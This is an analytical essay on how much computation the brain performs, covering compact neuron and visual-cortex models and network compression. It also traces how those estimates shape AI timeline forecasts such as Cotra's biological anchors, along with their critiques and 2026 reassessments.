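Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, fitted a different kind of model to the same data. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores about 20 numbers that fade at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these numbers from their previous values and the new input. The seven-layer network, by contrast, reprocesses past input at every step.

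A second version, the Branch-ELM, adds up the signals from neighbouring synapses and passes the sums to the small network. This works because neighbouring inputs in the data usually belong to the same branch of the cell. The smallest version that Spieler and colleagues report has 45 branches, 15 stored numbers and 5,329 weights, compared with about 10 million weights in the seven-layer network.

The table also includes the integrate-and-fire neuron, a much older model that sums its inputs, lets the total leak away and spikes when it reaches a threshold. The compute for the ELM models is calculated here as two FLOPs per weight each millisecond, plus two per synapse to decay its signal.

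| Model of the cell | Weights | Spike score | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6e6 | 2.6e17 |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| ELM | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 1.1e8 | 1.1e19 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.7e7 | 1.7e18 |

The smallest model also predicts the voltage slightly better than the seven-layer network, with a typical error of 0.66 millivolts instead of 0.71. So within about two years, the computation needed for the same job fell by a factor of more than 1,000 with no loss of accuracy.

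The estimate could fall further. All the synaptic signals in the model fade at the same rate, so a computer could apply the fading to 45 branch totals instead of 2,925 separate signals. It could also skip inputs that aren't spiking. The remaining computation takes about 4,800 FLOPs per millisecond, or 5e6 FLOP/s, per neuron. For the whole brain, that comes to 5e17 FLOP/s, only five times the top of the mechanistic range.

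Calculating less often might also reduce the computation needed. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano expects that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out all its spikes for that period at once. The period can be no longer than the time it takes the neuron's own spikes to travel round a loop and affect its input.

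Multiplying by 1e11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Only 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum with very few inputs. At 5e6 FLOP/s each, the cortical neurons would need 8e16 FLOP/s. But the modeled neuron's 1,278 inputs are near the low end for a cortical neuron, and a cell with 10,000 might need a larger model.

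The spike score is also less impressive than it looks. A cell that spikes once a second is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, so a false alarm rate of 0.2% would add two false spikes for every real one, yet would barely lower a score that averages over all false alarm rates. Nobody knows how much such errors would matter to the brain. Both models also imitate a simulation, which may leave out something important.

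### Why imitation may cost more than the neuron's job

Amodei gave Carlsmith a reason to expect that a neuron's branches add little computation. Suppose a simple model adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the total. At one FLOP per addition and ten for the function, it needs 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body does the same with their ten outputs, the total is 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more functions than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

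Several experts found this argument reasonable, though one was skeptical. The Branch-ELM partly supports it, since simple addition is good enough within each branch. But the model then lets every branch affect every stored number. This mixing goes beyond a simple tree and accounts for most of the 4,800 FLOPs.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test of what a neuron can do. If a pyramidal cell is equivalent to a seven-layer network, it should be able to learn to classify handwritten digits. Christiano was very skeptical that a single cortical neuron could do this. Carlsmith points out that we may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do what the supercomputer does.

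Larger ELM models, with 150 stored numbers and around 100,000 weights, can do some hard tasks, such as judging whether a path connects two dots in a picture that arrives one pixel at a time. Spieler and colleagues warn against concluding that real neurons can learn these tasks, because they trained the models with a method that brains probably don't use.

Imitating a neuron can take far more computation than doing its job. One locust neuron, for example, helps the insect jump out of the way of approaching objects. Researchers think the physics of its branches and cell body carries out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. Imitating every change in its voltage could take thousands of FLOPs per millisecond, while a program that only had to warn the locust would need a handful.

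### Compact models of V4 neurons

For living neurons, the best evidence on compression comes from V4. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) first built a very large model, with about 60 million weights, from recordings of three monkeys over 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures. The model passed each picture through part of ResNet50, an image classifier, and then through a set of smaller networks whose predictions were averaged. It predicted 60% of the explainable variance in a typical neuron, compared with 45% for ResNet50's features alone.

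Cowley and colleagues then compressed the large model in two steps. First, they used it to predict each neuron's responses to 12 million pictures, and trained a five-layer network with 100 filters per layer to reproduce those predictions. Training a small network to copy a large one is called distillation. They then pruned the small network by removing the filters that contributed least and retraining what was left, and stopped when the predictions had become 5% worse than the large model's.

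The resulting models have roughly 12,000 weights each, about 5,000 times fewer than the large model. They predict 55% of the explainable variance, five percentage points less than the large model and ten more than ResNet50. The journal version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026), also reports strong compression in V1 and the inferior temporal cortex.

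Cutting the weights 5,000-fold doesn't cut the estimate for the brain by the same factor, because each compact model predicts a single neuron, while the large one served many, and each model reuses its filters across the picture. In the example Cowley and colleagues show, the last filters cover a grid of 28 by 28 positions, so most weights take part in at least 784 multiply-adds per picture. The model therefore needs about 2e7 FLOPs per picture, or 2e8 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is over ten times as much as the smallest Branch-ELM needs.

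The two figures are for different tasks. A Branch-ELM receives the spikes that reach one cell, but a V4 model starts from pixels, so it must also reproduce the processing in the retina and earlier visual areas. A separate model for each V4 neuron would repeat that processing every time. Cowley and colleagues found that the models use similar filters in their early layers and specialise later, so many neurons could probably share the early layers, as ganglion cells do in the salamander network. The saving for a whole area is unknown until someone builds the shared version and counts its FLOPs.

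### A fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a small model in another way. They started from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, for the parts of a fruit fly's visual system that detect motion. The map fixes the network's 45,669 neurons, their 64 types and their 1,513,231 connections. Neurons of the same type share their properties, so only 734 numbers have to be learned.

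The team set those numbers by training the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips, without using recordings of neural activity. Because the network can do the task about equally well with different settings, they trained 50 versions and studied the ten best.

They compared the results with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some of the fly's neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Together, the ten models predicted the correct preference for all 32 cell types with a preference known from experiments, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the best-known motion detectors and the neurons feeding them that don't detect motion. With the same wiring but random settings instead of trained ones, the models still predicted the preferences for light and dark well, but not the response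 to the direction of motion.

The model has only 734 learned numbers, which makes it easy to train, but each step still takes about 3e6 FLOPs because it uses all 1.5 million connections. At 1,000 steps a second, that would be 3e9 FLOP/s, or about 66,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The version of the Branch-ELM that uses the least compute needs about 75 times as much per neuron, but it also has far more inputs. Compute per input is similar, at about two FLOPs per millisecond for the fly and four for the pyramidal cell.

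A model of a real fly circuit can do a real task with very simple neurons. This result may not apply to the cortex, because many of the fly neurons don't spike and most are small enough to treat each as a single unit without branches.

### Cheaper networks for the same task

The computation that task-trained networks need has fallen more gradually. In the figures that Desislavov and colleagues collected, GoogLeNet needed 3.0 billion FLOPs per picture in 2014 to classify 69.8% of ImageNet correctly. By 2017, MobileNet reached 70.6% with 1.14 billion, a 2.6-fold reduction in three years. The thirteenfold reduction from Inception-v4, first released in 2016, to EfficientNet-B2 also took about three years.

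Desislavov and colleagues found that a network that sets a new record usually needs a great deal of computation, and that within a couple of years someone builds one about as accurate that needs much less. The same happened with tests of language understanding. An estimate based on a record-setting network, such as Zarncke's with CoAtNet-7, will therefore tend to be higher than one based on an equally accurate network built a few years later.

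Engineers can also compress a network after training it. Carlsmith cites Learn2Compress, a 2018 system that produced a classifier 22 times smaller than Inception v3 and four times smaller than MobileNet, with a 4.6 to 7% loss in accuracy. MobileNet was already designed to be small, so there was less to remove. EfficientNet-B2 was also designed to use little computation, so the saving from compressing it should be closer to four times than 22.

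If the Cerebras figures apply to B2, skipping zeros would reduce its compute by a factor of two to fifty, from 2e10 FLOP/s to between 4e8 and 1e10. We can't simply multiply this by the saving from pruning, because filters that nearly always output zero are obvious ones to prune, and removing them leaves fewer zeros to skip. Some recent networks have this kind of saving built in. Kimi K2 uses only about 3% of its trillion weights for each token, so the estimate based on it already includes the saving.

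If all these methods together cut the computation needed for the classifier in Carlsmith's middle scenario to a tenth, the corrected estimate would fall from 2e15–2e16 FLOP/s to 2e14–2e15 FLOP/s. This assumes that the compressed network still does everything the original did.

### What a smaller network may lose

A compressed network can keep most of its measured score and still lose some abilities. Suppose 2% of the test pictures require the network to recognise things from their shadows. If the engineers accept a 5% drop in the score, they could remove that ability and the smaller network would still pass. Rarely needed abilities, such as spotting Baccus's tiger in the bushes, are the most likely to be lost, because the filters they depend on contribute little to the average score.

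Cowley and colleagues checked for losses of this kind. They used their compact models to design pictures that should make particular neurons fire strongly, then showed these pictures to the monkeys. The neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly as they did to ordinary pictures. Tiny changes to a photograph also raised or lowered the responses as the models predicted. But the models overestimated responses to pictures unlike those in their training. They predicted that the artificial pictures would work better than the best natural ones, when the two worked about equally well.

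Large networks can also differ even when their scores are equal. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Differences appeared when researchers used the models to create images for controlling how strongly neurons fire.

A bigger problem for the estimates is that a small network may be able to store a skill that only a larger one can learn from limited data. When Cowley and colleagues trained the small five-layer network directly on the recordings, it predicted only 11% of the explainable variance. It needed the large model's predictions for 12 million pictures to do well. The brain has no larger brain to copy, so it may need some of its apparent excess capacity to learn. A compressed network is therefore a poor guide to the compute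 needed to learn a new skill, even though it is a fair replacement for one already learned.

Savings on one task may also not carry over to the whole brain. Christiano expects the brain to be within a factor of 10 or 100 of optimal at some demanding task. He compares it to a 1960s computer, which probably ran many wasteful programs but also some, such as those for sorting lists, that were already close to optimal. If he is right, a machine that can do everything a person can do needs enough compute for that demanding task, however little compute vision needs.

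### When the brain works harder than the task requires

The estimates so far could be too high because the network is wasteful, or too low because the brain is. Carlsmith's example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers illustrates how large the error can be. A computer does this in one FLOP, but the numbers have up to ten digits, so a person using the school method needs about 100 small multiplications and a lot of carrying.

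Suppose the person takes ten minutes and uses 1% of the brain. The computer uses 1/600 of a FLOP per second, and dividing by 1% gives 0.17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or one operation every six seconds.

Carlsmith also suspects that the neural effort of playing noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go does not rise in step with the FLOP/s a machine needs to play them as well as people do. Moravec allowed for this by assuming that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one thirtieth efficiency. Without that assumption, his comparison with Deep Blue would have given an estimate thirty times lower.

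Vision is a safer basis for the estimate than translation, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve it. Written language is only about five thousand years old, and translating a text is closer to a learned skill like chess than to spotting food. If people translate a tenth as efficiently as they see, Drexler's translation-based estimate should rise from 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

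## How the estimates are used in AI forecasts

Carlsmith's study was part of Open Philanthropy's work on when AI might be able to do the things people do. For that purpose he needed one overall judgment, which he based mostly on the mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He gave a little weight to the functional estimates from the visual cortex and even less to those from retina networks.

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required. The higher figure is close to a physical limit based on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7e21 erasures a second, so the brain can't exceed about 7e21 FLOP/s if each FLOP's worth of computation erases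 at least one bit. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, but some of the experts he interviewed were quite confident in it, and his other methods gave lower figures. He also warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people who expect low requirements.

In 2020 a V100 graphics chip ran at about 1e14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Ten of them would have supplied 1e15 FLOP/s for about $100,000. If Carlsmith is right that this is enough, the arithmetic needed to run a human-level system was already cheap. Forecasts also have to account for training, which takes far more computation.

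### From brain compute to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She starts with 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and assumes the AI model needs ten times as much, 1e16, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Next she estimates the model's size. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOPs per weight in each forward pass, and she expects 0.1 to 10 passes a second to be enough. She settles on about 30 FLOP/s per weight from these ranges, which gives 3e14 weights, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

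The compute needed for training is then

**T = M × H × 1,700 × N^0.8**

where M is the model's running cost in FLOP/s and N is its number of weights. The last part, 1,700 × N^0.8, is the number of training examples, which Cotra extrapolates from existing networks. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, H might be about a second. For learning a new profession, it might be years.

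With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of Cotra's medium range, the formula gives

**1e16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 = 2e35 FLOPs**

Cotra's own median is 3e34, because she uses probability distributions instead of single values. She calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible, so she treats short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses. Three other hypotheses are based on different biological quantities.

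| Hypothesis | Basis | Median training compute (FLOPs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Seconds to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Hours to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
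| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low.

To get a date, Cotra projects how much compute a project could afford. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on training doubles every two years after 2025. Taking 2.5 years for the algorithms, these trends add up to 1.3 doublings a year:

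**1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3**

Effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, would therefore grow about 2.5-fold each year.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOPs in 2020, so a billion-dollar project could afford 1e26. Reaching 3e34 from there takes 28 doublings, or about 22 years. If the billion-dollar project happens in 2025, 3e34 FLOPs becomes affordable in 2047. Cotra's full calculation combines all the hypotheses and limits how far spending can rise and prices can fall. It gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounds to 2050.

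### How far the brain figure moves the date

If the brain needs 1e16 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the compute needed to run the model and its number of weights both rise tenfold. The number of training examples rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, so training takes 63 times as much compute. At 1.3 doublings a year, those six doublings delay the forecast date by 4.6 years.

The table repeats the calculation for larger changes. The last column uses a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, which Epoch AI later measured.

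| Change in the brain figure (FLOP/s) | Increase in training compute | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 to 1e16 | 63 | 4.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 2e13 to 7e17 | 1.5e8 | 21 years | 8 years |
| 1e15 to 1e21 | 6e10 | 28 years | 10 years |

The middle row covers the whole range of the corrected visual cortex scenarios, so on Cotra's assumptions, an error of more than four orders of magnitude in the brain figure would shift the date by about two decades. The delays could be longer if growth slows, as Cotra expects. These delays apply only to the three horizon hypotheses. The lifetime and genome figures rise only tenfold when the brain figure rises tenfold, and the evolution figure depends mostly on estimates for worms.

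### Does the brain tell us what AI will need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejects the whole approach. His 2021 *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an invented dialogue that starts with Moravec predicting human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost useless for predicting how much the other will need. He expected that if human-level AI arrived around 2040, its makers would use a method nobody yet knew rather than apply existing training methods to a model with 3e14 weights.

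Cotra replies that her forecast doesn't depend on anyone using the method she describes. By the time a brute-force method is affordable, someone will plausibly have used it or found a cheaper one. Her date is therefore a soft upper limit, just as a functional estimate gives a sufficient amount of compute, not the minimum.

Yudkowsky objected that the brute-force method might not work with any amount of computing. He suspected that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. This part of his argument looks weak because language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, although developers have also changed how they train them. His doubts about the date hold up better, because if a method that needs less computing can arrive at any time, an upper limit is little help in predicting when it will.

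### A gaming computer or a million times 1e15

Byrnes accepts the brain's computing as an upper limit on what AI needs, but his estimate of that limit is much lower. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had known how to build one for a few years. The card runs at about 8e13 FLOP/s.

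His upper limit of 1e14 FLOP/s counts one FLOP for each spike through a synapse, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He would reduce it by perhaps another factor of 100, because imitating neurons takes more computation than performing the same function directly. He says he has no justification for that number.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle for his gaming computer. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, although the rest of the computer can hold more.

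Byrnes differs from Cotra much more on training compute than on the brain's compute. He points out that by the time a person is a competent 20-year-old engineer, their brain has done only about 20 times the computation it does in one year of work. At 1e14 FLOP/s, 20 years is 6e22 FLOPs, a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. His estimate for the brain is a tenth of Cotra's, but a machine that could learn as efficiently as a child would need about 500 billion times less training compute than her medium-horizon median.

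At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They are very unsure how much computation human-level AI will need compared with the brain, and give an 80% chance that the two amounts will be within four orders of magnitude of each other. They also estimate that computers are about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. They conclude that human-level AI has a 16% chance of running for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent.

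Most of that pessimism comes from the estimate of the brain's computing needs. At Cotra's 2020 price, $25 bought 2.5e18 FLOPs, enough to run a machine at 7e14 FLOP/s for an hour. So before Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, hardware had nearly reached the target if the brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s, but was five orders of magnitude short if it needs 1e20. Estimates based on the retina networks and on the seven-layer imitation of one neuron, which turned out to be far larger than necessary, were also this high.

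However, a lower brain figure alone would not overturn their conclusion. They multiply ten probabilities, including a 60% chance of finding the right algorithms and a 70% chance of avoiding disruption by war, to get 0.4%. Raising the 16% to 100% brings the total to 2.5%. Their 46% chance of making enough chips and electricity also depends on how much compute the AI needs, and raising that to 100% as well gives about 5%. The rest of their pessimism comes from steps unrelated to the brain's computing needs.

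### Assessments in 2026

By 2026, many forecasters thought a date in the 2050s was too late. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the error mainly to the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures they improved by 200% a year, or threefold. Training compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, and together these give the 10.7-fold annual growth used in the table above.

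Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source, a study of image classifiers, found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Alexander cites later research suggesting that progress is faster on hard tasks than on an easy one like matching AlexNet.

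Algorithms may account for slightly less of the error than he suggests. Cotra's long-run rates imply annual growth of about 1.9-fold in actual compute and 1.3-fold from algorithms. The measured rates are 3.6 and 3.0, so algorithms explain a little over half of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra, who expected spending to rise faster than her long-run rate until 2025.

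In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that when John Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's figures, the date moved to 2030. Alexander argues that the choice of biological hypotheses mattered much less. Keeping only the hypothesis based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest hypotheses cancel out.

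A critic replied that this cancelling is a reason to distrust the method. The evolution hypothesis mostly counts computation by nematode worms, which has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. If the process that produced this hypothesis also produced the more sensible ones, averaging them can't make the result reliable. The critic also thought Alexander was too quick to dismiss Yudkowsky's prediction of new methods, because letting models compute longer before answering had brought a large gain that Cotra's model didn't include. Others answered that this gain was small compared with the many orders of magnitude that came from larger training runs, and that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

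The critic is right about the worms, but removing them hardly changes the forecast. A more serious problem is that Alexander compares the corrected date of 2030 with what other forecasters now expect, not with the actual arrival of transformative AI. The agreement shows that Cotra's model can match other forecasts with corrected growth rates. It doesn't test the brain figure, because growth is so fast that a tenfold error in that figure would move the date by less than two years.

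GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOPs to train in 2020. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from there, it would reach roughly 5e29 in 2026, which is well above the lifetime median of 1e28 and about a twentieth of the short-horizon median. At the same rate, it would reach the medium-horizon median in about 2031.

### What AI systems of late 2026 show

METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person takes to do them. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of which are software tasks.

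At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain would use about 1e20 FLOPs in 27 hours. Kimi K2, whose size is published, uses 6.4e10 FLOPs per token, so it could process 1.5 billion tokens with the same amount of computation. An agent using Kimi K2 that processed 100 million tokens on the task would use a fifteenth of the brain's total. But Kimi K2 dates from 2025 and is not the model that reached 27 hours, and the companies with the strongest models generally don't publish their sizes. If one of those models used ten times as much computation per token, 100 million tokens would take about two thirds of the brain's total, not counting the extra computation needed to refer back to a long record of earlier work.

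These figures fit Carlsmith's view that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough and make a requirement of 1e20 hard to believe, at least for this kind of work. The brain may use far more computation than programming requires, as it does for mental arithmetic, so the figures don't measure how much the brain uses. A model that fails at some other task doesn't necessarily need more FLOP/s, since better training might be enough.

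The difference between brain-based estimates and published figures for the computation AI models use also matters for forecasts of how many AI systems there will be. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s, and one of his two approaches starts from the projected supply of AI chips. An approach like this needs a figure for the computation each mind uses. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, 300 million minds running constantly would need 3e23 FLOP/s. If each used as much as Kimi K2 does at the speed of speech, they would need 6e19 FLOP/s, about 5,000 times less.
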